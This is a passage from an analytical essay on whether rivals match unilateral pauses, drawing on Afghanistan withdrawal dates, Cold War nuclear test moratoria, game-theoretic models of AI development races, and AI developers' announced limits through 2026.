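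The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Miller quotes, offers a reason why a fixed date puts so little pressure on an ally. For pressure to work, the ally has to believe that its protector will leave if it does nothing and stay if it improves. A fixed date makes only the threat to leave believable. If the protector will leave anyway, the ally's officials may prefer to look after themselves. Miller thinks this probably happened, though he did not investigate it.

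A developer that pauses until a set date to give a government time to write safety rules could run into the same problem. Officials would have more reason to act if the developer promised to extend the pause for as long as they were making progress.

### What carries over to AI developers

A withdrawing army leaves the contest, but a developer that pauses intends to come back, which reverses its competitor's incentive to wait. The Taliban could expect a much weaker opponent after 2014, when the coalition kept only about 12,000 troops in Afghanistan, down from a peak of up to 140,000. A pausing developer's competitor should expect a stronger opponent after the pause than during it, because the developer will still have its staff and computing capacity and may also have fixed whatever made it stop. The competitor's best opportunity comes during the pause, so the Afghan pattern of calm followed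 by a surge is a poor guide to what it will do.

The pattern fits better when the end date applies to supervision. If two developers agree to let outside inspectors monitor their training for a year, one that plans to break the rules could obey them until the inspectors leave. Replacing the date with a condition, such as six months without an incident, would not solve the problem, because the developer could hide its incidents or postpone its riskiest training.

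In Fetzer and colleagues' account, the Taliban gained by waiting because NATO could not easily return after it left. If inspectors of AI developers kept the right to return at short notice, a developer planning to cheat would gain much less by waiting for them to leave. It would still benefit from not having to follow the rules between visits, but it could not count on the inspectors staying away.

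The research on public doubt matters most for condition-based pauses. If a developer's executives openly disagree about when to restart, outsiders might be able to influence the decision, as with the United States in Iraq in 2006. A competitor that wanted the pause to last could draw attention to the developer's safety failures or encourage regulators to ask for more tests. It would gain less from this if the developer had already committed to a date. But insurgents in Iraq could put direct pressure on the United States by killing soldiers, and even they seem to have responded to American doubts only slightly or not at all. A competitor has much weaker means of pressure, so a developer probably has little to fear from discussing its doubts in public.

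## Did rivals answer pauses in weapons testing, and did a date or a condition work better?

A nuclear test moratorium is a closer parallel to an AI pause than a military withdrawal is, because a government that stops testing stays in the competition and can start again. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) paused testing several times between 1958 and 1996, sometimes until a set date and sometimes on a condition. Official records, most of them American, show how each government interpreted the other's restraint.

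### Eisenhower's year and Khrushchev's condition

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, but reserved the right to resume if other countries continued. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, called the announcement peculiar because Moscow had just finished an unusually intense series of tests. He also objected that it promised a halt in "bold headlines" but added in "small type" that it might test again if the United States went ahead with its already announced series.

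The United States went ahead with its tests, and Khrushchev counted more than thirty American explosions between late April and late July. In *Memorandum From Cumming (INR) to John Foster Dulles*, an intelligence note for the secretary of state, Cumming thought the evidence suggested that Moscow was exploiting a normal gap between its own tests. The Soviets usually tested in August and autumn, so they gave up little testing by halting in spring.

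On 22 August, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own tests. The United States would then renew the suspension a year at a time if an inspection system was working and arms control was making "satisfactory progress".

In a reply that Arkadev (1958) forwarded to the United Nations in *Letter dated 6 September 1958*, Khrushchev called a one-year suspension meaningless because preparing the next series took exactly a year. A government that can keep preparing during a pause gives up no tests if the pause is no longer than the preparations. Time's *The Atom* put the American preparation time for a full-scale test at 18 months, in which case the offer would have constrained the United States even less than Khrushchev supposed.

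American officials had seen the same difficulty. According to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, a secret record of a White House meeting that August, the diplomat Christian Herter warned against a nine-month pause because the United States would seem to be stopping only until it was ready for another series of tests in the middle of the next year.

Khrushchev disliked the renewal conditions too. He argued that Western governments could obstruct disarmament and then cite the lack of progress as a reason to test.

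Eisenhower (1958) complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the Soviet Union was still testing in early November, after the talks had opened in Geneva. His own offer now left him free to test, but he held off, and the Soviet tests ended. In August 1959 he extended the American suspension by two months, to 31 December. The Soviet government then pledged not to test "if the Western Powers do not resume tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons", as The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959) reported. *Time* pointed out that Washington now had to either take the blame for testing first or let the suspension stand.

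The United States in effect continued its moratorium on nuclear testing after the end date. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) said that the United States would be free to test from the new year but would announce any resumption in advance. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested for another 20 months.

On 30 August 1961 Moscow announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It cited France, an American ally that had begun testing in February 1960. The Soviet Union had pledged not to test unless "the Western Powers" resumed testing. The pledge didn't list those powers, so Moscow could argue that France's tests had released it from the pledge. But France had never tested before 1960, so its tests were not a resumption.

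The American intelligence agencies looked for other motives. According to the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), they suspected that earlier in 1961 Soviet leaders had expected the United States to test first and take the blame. When it didn't, the Soviet leaders probably decided in late July to resume testing. Their military wanted tests, most urgently for missile defence, and the leaders also wanted to look tough over Berlin, where Western governments had refused to make concessions. So ending the pause was itself a signal of resolve, and the White House (1961) took it as one, declaring that the Soviet Union was testing the "will and determination of the free world".

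Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that the Soviet Union had carried out more than 40 tests in two months, after preparing in secret for many months. He announced that the United States would resume testing in the atmosphere, and said he thought Soviet leaders would attribute further restraint "not to goodwill, but to a failure of will" (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962).

Kennedy also had a practical objection to open-ended pauses. He said top scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never take place, and large laboratories could not stay on standby waiting for another country to break an agreement. A government planning to end the pause avoids this problem because it knows when the pause will end. A limit tied to a condition has no set date for a rival to wait for, but a government willing to interpret the condition loosely can choose when to declare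 that it has failed, and prepare for that moment while its rival's readiness declines.

### Kennedy's pledge and Osgood's small steps

Kennedy ruled out another indefinite moratorium in his January 1963 *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*. But in a speech at American University on 10 June that year, he announced something close to one. He said the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", and added, "We will not be the first to resume."

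The United States gave up little by making the pledge, which did not cover underground tests, and officials kept preparing for atmospheric ones. The State Department lists decisions from a meeting on 18 June, eight days after the speech, about overseas atmospheric tests and improvements to the Johnston Island test site. The United States could therefore have answered a Soviet test fairly quickly, which reduced the danger that Kennedy had described in 1962.

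Moscow matched Kennedy's pledge, and on 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. He said this the day after negotiators had initialled the treaty, and he was praising the whole speech, so his remark is weak evidence that the pledge changed his mind. An Ohio newspaper, however, called the speech an "appeasement cue", according to CFR's *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*.

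The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a strategy of this sort in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side publicly announces a conciliatory step, invites the other to reciprocate in some form, and carries out the step. *Clinton St. Quarterly* (1987) quotes Osgood's rules, under which the initiator should continue for a considerable time even without a response, but take larger risks only as the opponent reciprocates.

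Osgood knew that this could look like weakness, meaning low resolve to defend oneself. He therefore advised a "measured response" if the opponent makes a hostile move. According to Russia Matters, the response should be strong enough to show that the initiator is not weak, but not so strong that it prevents further progress.

In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the events of 1963 as a test of the idea. Five days after the speech, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days the two governments had agreed on a hotline. The Soviet Union then began to offer its own initiatives. By autumn West Germany was objecting, an election year was approaching, and Washington thought hopes were too high. Etzioni thought the experiment stopped because it was succeeding so well that the United States had to keep reciprocating or spoil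 the new mood.

One objection is that the White House wasn't deliberately testing GRIT. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. But a strategy can work for people who have never heard of it. A stronger objection is that the pledge broke one of Osgood's main rules, because Kennedy promised to stop only as long as others did, while Osgood wanted the initiator to keep going even if the other side didn't respond.

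No one can separate the effect of Kennedy's pledge to halt atmospheric tests from the events around it. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and Kennedy used the same speech to announce test-ban talks already arranged for Moscow. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) credits the halt in testing with leading quickly to the treaty, but the treaty might well have followed without it. Both sides could also reverse most of what they did that summer, and both kept testing underground, so the exchange is weak evidence about whether a rival will match a step that requires serious sacrifice.

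### Nineteen months without an answer

Mikhail Gorbachev followed Osgood's advice to persist more closely than Kennedy had. The Soviet Union halted all nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, initially until 1 January 1986, and the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Gorbachev would extend the halt if the United States joined in. The United States never joined, but the Soviet Union still went almost 19 months without testing. In December 1986, the Soviet Union counted 24 American tests since its halt began.

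Ronald Reagan's first explanation was that the United States lagged behind in perfecting sophisticated weapons, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* (1985). He offered to stop testing once it had caught up. His officials later added that nuclear weapons were still important to American deterrence, and that the two countries first needed better ways to verify their existing treaties. None of these reasons depended on whether Gorbachev was sincere, so in the terms of the earlier tables, Washington behaved like a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

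FBIS (1986), the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that the extension announced that August was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States rather than at his administration.

Washington did take more interest when Gorbachev offered a way to verify the halt. On 5 December 1985 he wrote to Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome if the United States joined it. Time reported that the administration suddenly began to listen, because the Soviet Union had refused such visits for 25 years. Reagan did not stop testing, but he suggested that experts meet. By the following March, according to the White House (1986), he was inviting Soviet experts to Nevada to examine an American measuring system and watch a test.

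Gorbachev extended the halt to 31 March 1986, then replaced the date with a condition, promising not to test until the United States did, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't* reported. The United States tested in April. Moscow declared itself free to resume but did not. In May, while speaking about the Chernobyl disaster, Gorbachev extended the halt to 6 August, and on 18 August he extended it again to 1 January 1987 (Los Angeles Times, 1986). That December, the Soviet government said it could not "show unilateral restraint indefinitely" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). It resumed testing in February 1987, about three weeks after an American test.

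Repeated extensions affected what Washington could believe in two ways. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American officials at first thought Moscow equally likely to be sincere or to be filling a gap between tests. Suppose also that each time the halt expired, a sincere government had a 20% chance of resuming tests and an opportunistic one an 80% chance.

| | Chance that Moscow is sincere | Chance that it resumes at the next expiry |
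|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After one extension | 80% | 32% |
| After two extensions | 94% | 24% |

Each extension of a testing pause makes the restraint more believable and the threat to resume testing less believable. An American government that wanted to keep testing would have learned that it could do so for some time without provoking Soviet tests. Gorbachev had given up about a year and a half of testing to show that he was sincere, but doubt about his sincerity was not what kept the United States from joining the pause.

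### The American moratorium of 1992

The United States did eventually answer a Soviet moratorium, after pressure from Congress. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another year without tests, and Boris Yeltsin, who soon succeeded him in Moscow, confirmed it and asked the United States to reciprocate. *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) describes how members of both parties in Congress responded with a bill to halt American testing. President George H. W. Bush signed the amended version "very reluctantly" in October 1992. Congress had applied the kind of domestic pressure that FBIS had thought Gorbachev wanted in 1986. By 1992 the Cold War was over, and George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader, could argue that a moratorium would help Yeltsin against his own generals.

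The law combined dates with a condition. The version described in the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* would stop all testing until 1 July 1993, then allow the government up to 15 safety tests before a final cut-off on 30 September 1996. After that, a test by any other country would lift the ban.

Bill Clinton never used the allowance. In July 1993 he extended the moratorium to September 1994 "as long as no other nation tests", according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Adds 15 Months to Ban on Nuclear Tests* reported that he acknowledged more tests would have some benefits, but thought they would encourage other countries to test and undercut American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

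China tested in October 1993. Clinton ordered the Energy Department to prepare for tests in 1994, but the White House (1993) said his decision would also depend on factors such as progress towards a test-ban treaty. In March 1994 he extended the moratorium for another year. China tested again in June, and France, which had stopped in 1992, resumed in 1995. The United States still had not resumed testing when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, by which time China and France had finished their tests. Britain did not test during this period either, but it had little choice because it tested in Nevada.

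China and France may simply have wanted to complete their programmes before a treaty banned testing. If so, the expected ban gave them a reason to hurry, much as a follower might speed up while a leader pauses. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, nonetheless credited the moratorium with "a significant contribution" to non-proliferation, in remarks printed in the Congressional Record. She was defending her own administration's policy, but her claim is plausible, since negotiating a test ban while carrying out tests would have been awkward.

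### A pledge with no end date

In April 2022 the United States promised to stop testing missiles that destroy satellites and scatter debris, and set no end date. Russia had carried out such a test five months earlier. Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, hoped the pledge would help establish norms of responsible behaviour in space. Like Kennedy's 1963 pledge, it required little sacrifice. *UK and South Korea Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests* (2022) calls it very narrow because there are many other ways to attack a satellite.

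By the end of 2022, nine countries had joined the United States in promising not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests, and three more had joined by April 2023, according to *3 more countries pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests* (2023). In a United Nations committee, 154 states voted for an American resolution supporting the promise. China, Russia and India are the only other countries to have carried out such tests, and *U.S.-Led ASAT Test Moratorium Gains Ground* (2022) reports that China and Russia voted against the resolution and India abstained. The countries that joined may have strengthened a norm. But because they had never carried out such a test, their promises are no evidence that a rival will match a pause.

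### Dates, renewable dates and conditions

The announced terms were a poor guide to when testing would start again.

| Limit | Announced end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, March 1958 | When others test | The United States tested from April, and Moscow resumed in the autumn |
| United States, August 1958 | After one year, renewable | The suspension lapsed after 14 months, but the United States did not test until the Soviet Union had |
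| Soviet Union, August 1959 | When the Western powers resume | Moscow resumed in September 1961, before the United States or Britain had |
| United States, June 1963 | When another state tests in the atmosphere | A treaty replaced the pledge within two months |
| Soviet Union, August 1985 | After five months, renewable | Moscow kept extending the halt, even after the United States had broken its condition |
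| United States, July 1993 | September 1994, or when another nation tests | China tested in October 1993, and the United States kept extending the moratorium |

Who had to act to end a pause seems to have mattered more than whether it had a date. Both pauses survived because someone would have had to take an unpopular step to end them. When Eisenhower's date passed, the United States could have tested without breaking its word, but it would have had to be the first to resume, in public, after a clear Soviet promise to hold off. After 1992, a president who wanted to test needed more than an expired date, because the amendment, as printed in the Congressional Record, let the government spend money on a test only if the law's requirements permitted it.

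Renewable dates also help states that are unsure how an agreement's benefits will be divided. In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains that such states often sign for a limited time so they can find out and then renegotiate. A fixed term also limits the harm to any state that turns out to have made a bad bargain. If renegotiating is difficult, states will want a longer term. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, her main case, initially ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

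On this account, parties may set an end date because they don't yet know how the agreement will affect them, rather than because they have little resolve to keep it. Eisenhower's offer fits this explanation, since a first year would have shown whether inspections worked. But Koremenos studied terms that states negotiate together. Eisenhower proposed that Washington check each year whether its own requirements had been met, and Khrushchev had no reason to trust that judgement.

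Conditions vary in how much room they leave for judgement. Kennedy's condition, that other states not test in the atmosphere, would have been hard to invoke falsely because anyone could tell whether they had. Washington could decide for itself what counted as "satisfactory progress". Even a condition about other countries' tests left some room, and Moscow cited French tests to justify resuming its own in 1961. This discretion can also favour restraint, since Gorbachev and Clinton both continued their pauses after a rival had given them an excuse to end them.

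Rivals matched a pause mainly when they already wanted one. In 1963 both leaders were looking for a treaty, and in 1992 Congress wanted to stop testing. Governments that thought they were behind, or had a series of tests ready, kept testing whatever the other side had promised. The cases are too few, and the governments differed in too many other ways, to show that dates generally work better than conditions. A government or company that wants a rival to rely on its condition should at least choose one the rival can check. OpenAI's pause on its largest training run resembles Eisenhower's renewal terms more than Kennedy's pledge, because OpenAI will decide when the evidence is good enough, and outsiders cannot detect a training run as easily as an explosion.

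## Would a competitor match one AI developer's pause?

During the Cold War, governments matched a rival's testing pause mainly when they already wanted to stop. Three formal models from 2026 help explain when an AI developer, or a country, would want to pause. In all three, a disaster caused by one player hurts both, so a rival's willingness to slow down depends heavily on how likely or how bad it thinks that disaster would be.

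### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster occurs, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

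If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and racing forever is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Even a cooperative rival might not match a pause immediately. In Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative equilibrium, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety slows down while the follower keeps racing. Once the follower draws level, both advance only as fast as safety does. In one of their examples, a firm with a small lead earns 0.345 for each unit of its current profit by racing. If it instead slows down until the rival draws level, it earns 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, and the same formulas give 0.370 if the rival slows down too. The leader therefore risks little by slowing first, and gains on average if there is more than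 about a 17% chance that the rival will join it.

In that version, firms see each other's progress at once. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm keeps a new model secret for a fixed time *L* before deploying it, so its rival discovers cheating only after that lag. Both firms start at the slower pace. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, and *r* the rate at which firms discount future profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. If disaster strikes at a constant rate λ whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, their Proposition 4 has three cases.

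| Rate of disaster | Can both firms keep to the slower pace? |
|---|---|
| λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β) | No, however short the lag |
| (1 − *g*)(α − β) ≤ λ < (1 − *g*)α | Only if *B*(*L*) ≤ *P* |
| λ ≥ (1 − *g*)α | Yes, however long the lag |

*P* is what a firm earns by keeping to the slower pace. *B*(*L*) is what it earns by racing against a rival that keeps to the slower pace for a time *L* and then races too:

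P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

B(L) = 1/k − (1/k − 1/n) e^(−kL)

where *k* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ and *n* = *r* − α + β + λ.

Suppose α is 0.6, β is 0.3 and *r* is 0.5, all invented yearly rates, and safety advances at half of full speed. The two cutoffs for λ are then 0.15 and 0.3. If λ is 0.2, or roughly an 18% chance of disaster in a year, *P* is 2.86 and *B*(*L*) is 4 − 1.5e^(−0.25*L*). These are equal when *L* is about 1.09 years, so the firms can cooperate if they discover cheating within 13 months. That limit falls to about two months if λ is 0.16 and rises to 34 months if λ is 0.25.

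A longer detection lag helps a firm that cheats, because the firm builds a lead that its rival never makes up. With a 13-month lag, a firm racing at twice the agreed speed is six and a half months of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival notices. Above the higher cutoff, the lag stops mattering because a firm would keep to the safe pace even if its rival could never find out.

These results show only that cooperation is possible. In the version with a lag, racing is also an equilibrium for any length of lag and any level of danger. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a secret model is harmless and earns nothing until the firm deploys it. The Hugging Face break-in shows that real models can do damage before deployment. A firm that cheats could also use its secret model to speed up its own research, which would increase its lead.

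### How long a leader can wait

A developer that pauses alone can't wait indefinitely for its rival to join. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leading country competes with a follower that advances partly by its own research and partly by copying. Copying slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, and its own research continues at a constant speed,

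catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where *u* is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own progress at the moment the leader stops. A follower six months behind catches up in about 8.3 months if half of its progress was copied, and in about 12 if four-fifths was.

A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. But its lead still shrinks, which leaves less time for any later pause.

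In the paper's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues safety research, the chance falls to 29%, close to the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. A joint pause has the advantage that it can last longer, and at 24 months it lowers the chance to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from both countries' programmes. Pausing alone helps much less if the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, lowering the risk only from 99% to 94%.

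A separate game models whether both countries would keep to a joint pause. They first agree on how much to spend on monitoring, and then each either pauses or trains in secret. The payoffs, not counting the cost of monitoring, are as follows, with the leader's first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower trains |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader trains | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

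This is a prisoner's dilemma, but if monitoring exposes cheating in time, the other country can restart and both get 1. About a 32% chance of exposure is enough to deter cheating, because a country that cheats then gets an average payoff of 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for cooperating. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, since cooperation gives it 2.5 instead of 1.

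The pause becomes harder to maintain over time, even if nobody cheats. Both countries keep adding computing capacity, so a secret training run started later would progress faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors therefore have to find cheating sooner, which costs more, and after about 19 months the cost exceeds what the countries gain. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until nearly month 32, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

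The game assumes that training will restart after three years. In this model, the last few months of a joint pause are safer, although backward induction suggests that a pause is weakest just before a known end date. A country gains from cheating only if it overtakes the leader, and a follower that starts too late cannot do so before the leader restarts. Even a follower that trained secretly for all three years would be ahead only temporarily. The leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, less than four months after restarting, because its research is much faster. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile only if the follower valued a temporary lead for its own sake.

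In the model, the leader has far more computing capacity than the follower. If they had equal capacity and the follower were still six months behind, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the original cost of monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic are probably closer to this case than to the one in the model.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. A safe win is worth 1 and, in the harshest version, a safe loss is worth nothing. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Loss of control harms each state by an amount *C*, which can be larger than 1. A state that pauses can still win, and does so safely.

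A state has a better chance of winning if it races while the other pauses. If the two are equally matched and there is little uncertainty about the technology, its chance rises from 50% to 82%. The table applies the paper's formulas to this case and to one where the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses even if the other races |
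|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | *C* of at least 1.6 | *C* of at least 8.9 |
| Leader | Always | *C* of at least 1.4 |
| Laggard | *C* of at least 3.6 | *C* of at least 16.4 |

Two equal states that think losing control would be four times as bad as winning would be good should match each other's pauses, but neither should pause alone. This is a stag hunt, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. If a leader and a laggard both put *C* at 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader's pause is then genuine restraint, but the laggard has no reason to match it.

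The answer depends largely on what "pause" means here. Two states that both pause still share the chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5 to each if they are equals. They would have less reason to agree to a pause in which nobody built superintelligence for a long time.

### What these models leave out about announcements

None of the three models includes signalling. The players know each other's aims, although a cheat can hide its actions for a while. By contrast, in Patell and Guest's game about restraint, the receiver does not know the sender's type. The three models therefore show when a rival would match a pause it believes in, but not whether it should believe an announcement.

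*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to that question with a model of two firms, each of which can stop for good and learns after a random delay if the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh first consider firms that see everything immediately and know each other to be rational. Once the technology is dangerous enough, both firms stop, because if one stops, the other sees it and no longer gains by continuing alone.

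In the next version of the model, a firm might be a type that will never stop, and its rival cannot tell whether it is. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they can stop together on an agreed date, but neither will stop first, and racing forever is also an equilibrium. With high trust, a firm will stop first if it thinks its rival would otherwise be likely enough to keep going.

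Faster news of a stop does not always help. In one numerical example, with time measured in years, each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that might stop. That little trust can be enough for both to stop because disaster is very likely within a few years. If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months on average, both can stop on an agreed date. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they race to disaster, because the delay is short enough that each firm prefers to wait and see whether its rival has stopped. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival will soon hear and follow.

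In this model, a developer that stops reveals its type, because the other type would never stop. But no report of a stop can be false in the model, and a stop is permanent, unlike any of the pauses in 2026.

An announcement could still affect a rival in two ways that these models don't include. Where both racing and cooperation are stable, a public statement might lead both sides to expect cooperation. It might also change the rival's estimate of the danger, which all the models treat as known. In the numerical example above, a company that raised its estimate of λ from 0.16 to 0.2 after a competitor's pause could tolerate a detection lag of 13 months instead of two. A competitor that explains what went wrong may therefore do more to encourage a matching pause than one that only proves it has stopped.

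### The case for going first

In June 2026, after Anthropic argued that AI development needed a pause but that it could not pause alone, some supporters of a pause urged the company to go first. They proposed that Anthropic stop capability work for three months, move its resources to safety research, let outsiders check, and ask other companies to join. They expected this to put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders had suggested that they would stop if others did. They argued that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos had already drawn governments' attention, and that the head of Germany's information security agency had responded by calling for a national AI safety institute.

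The main reply, which Anthropic gave, is that a less careful rival would take the lead. That risk depends on the length of the pause and the size of the lead. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, three months is too short for a follower to close a six-month gap, even with as much computing capacity as the leader. Three months would be enough if the lead were only a few weeks.

A leader can also increase the danger by slowing down, even if it keeps its lead. In one of the paper's simulations, the leader slows down whenever its monthly risk would exceed a ceiling. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% if there is no follower, but raises the global chance from 80% to 97% if a follower is racing. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most powerful, and the follower then nearly catches up, with equally powerful models but less safety knowledge.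 This suggests that condition-based limits may increase the danger if they take effect only once a developer's models are dangerous.

A careful leader would make the most difference if AI can be made safe only with unusual care or a few extra months of work, which does not seem unlikely. Supporters of a unilateral pause overlook this possibility when they reply that it hardly matters who leads. They argue that if capable AI systems can do most of the work of making AI safe, any leader will use them for this, since no company wants to lose control, and that if the problem is extremely hard, Anthropic will fail too.

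Critics also doubt that other companies would follow if one paused, and they point out that Anthropic could make such a dramatic gesture only once. Supporters had noted that Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use seemed to help its business. But that refusal is a poor guide to the effects of a pause, because customers who admire a company's principles may still leave if its models stop improving.

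### The case for pausing from behind

Another argument is that the laggard should pause first and prove to the leader that it has done so. A leader that no longer fears being overtaken can slow down and take more time over safety. If the laggard is going to lose anyway, it is better off losing to a leader that has done this.

Roussel and colleagues do not discuss this idea, but the payoffs in their model show how it could work. In this example, the leader and laggard are the same as before, but losing control is only as bad as winning is good, so *C* is 1. The leader's payoff comes first.

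| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.57, 0.26 |
| Leader races | 0.68, −0.12 | 0.60, −0.05 |

If the leader and the laggard choose at the same time, both race, because the laggard does better by racing whatever the leader does. If the laggard can commit to a pause before the leader chooses, the leader prefers to pause too, and both do better than in the race. The commitment must be binding, because once the leader has paused, the laggard would gain by racing (0.26 instead of 0.12). A leader that could not check the commitment would have to expect the laggard to race.

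The argument also requires the laggard to think the leader's victory would be tolerable, since a company or country that feared its rival more than it feared an accident would keep racing. The laggard must have little to gain from finishing second, but an AI company can often make good money from a model slightly worse than the best. And the leader must believe that no third competitor will take advantage of the delay, which is difficult when several companies are close behind.

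### Pledges that depend on what others do

A developer can protect itself by promising to pause only if others do. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so." They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

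A conditional pledge can change a rival's choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the version used earlier, each company gets 4 a month if both pause and 2 if both train, while one that trains alone gets 5. Suppose one company will pause for exactly as long as its rival does and can react instantly. The rival can no longer get 5 by training alone, so it must choose between 4 and 2, and it pauses.

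If the company needs *k* months to discover that its rival is training, the rival gets 5 for *k* months before the payoff drops to 2. Let δ again be the chance each month that the pause would otherwise continue. The rival will keep its word only if

δ^k ≥ 1/3

With a detection lag of one month, δ must be at least 33%, as before. The minimum rises to 69% if the lag is three months and 83% if it is six. A conditional pledge therefore needs fast verification. Outside evaluators placed inside companies could provide it, though antitrust law may limit what competitors can agree to.

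A conditional pledge is also weak evidence that a company is willing to pause. A company that expects at least one competitor to keep training can promise to stop if everyone else does and be fairly sure it will never have to. And if each company promises to pause only after the others have, they can all keep their promises and go on training. To start a pause, they need a common starting date or one company willing to go first for a short time.

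The threat to restart may not be credible either. A company that paused because it thought racing was extremely dangerous might not want to restart just because a rival had cheated. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, when the game uses the main scenario's 80% risk from racing, the leader would rather stay paused than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower from cheating. The threat becomes credible after about six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly. The rising cost of monitoring then ends the agreement about four months later.

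The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that companies could risk less at each step by agreeing on a minimum gap between major releases. They would perhaps start with a two-week delay and add two weeks after each release, up to a ceiling. Everyone can see release dates, and if one company broke the agreement, the others could shorten their gaps again. The post compares this with nuclear treaties that reduced arsenals over several years. It also argues that Chinese developers might accept because they are already months behind, so a few weeks would matter less to them.

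Compliance with the plan is easy to check because it restricts releases, which are public, but companies could keep training at full speed between them. Longer gaps between releases would also give companies more time to build up secret progress. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, that lag makes a slower pace harder to sustain. A release agreement would therefore need some way to check on models that companies have trained but not yet released.

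## What limits have AI developers announced, and did they keep them?

A competitor deciding whether to trust an AI developer's next pledge can check whether earlier ones were kept, but the record is short. By December 2026, most announcements of limits described something a developer was already doing or had finished doing, so they included no promise that could be broken.

| Limit | Date or condition | Promised beforehand? | Known cost | What followed |
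|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause (September 2023) | Whenever its models outgrew its safeguards | Yes | None, since it led to no disclosed pause | Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | No end date | Yes | A Pentagon label as a supply-chain risk, and lawsuits | Anthropic kept the limits, and courts disagreed about the label |
| Anthropic's freeze on changes to its training environments (April 2026) | About a month | No | Not disclosed | Anthropic repaired them and reported the freeze in August |
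| Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview (April 2026) | No date | No | Lost sales of unknown value | Anthropic released a comparable model to the public in June |
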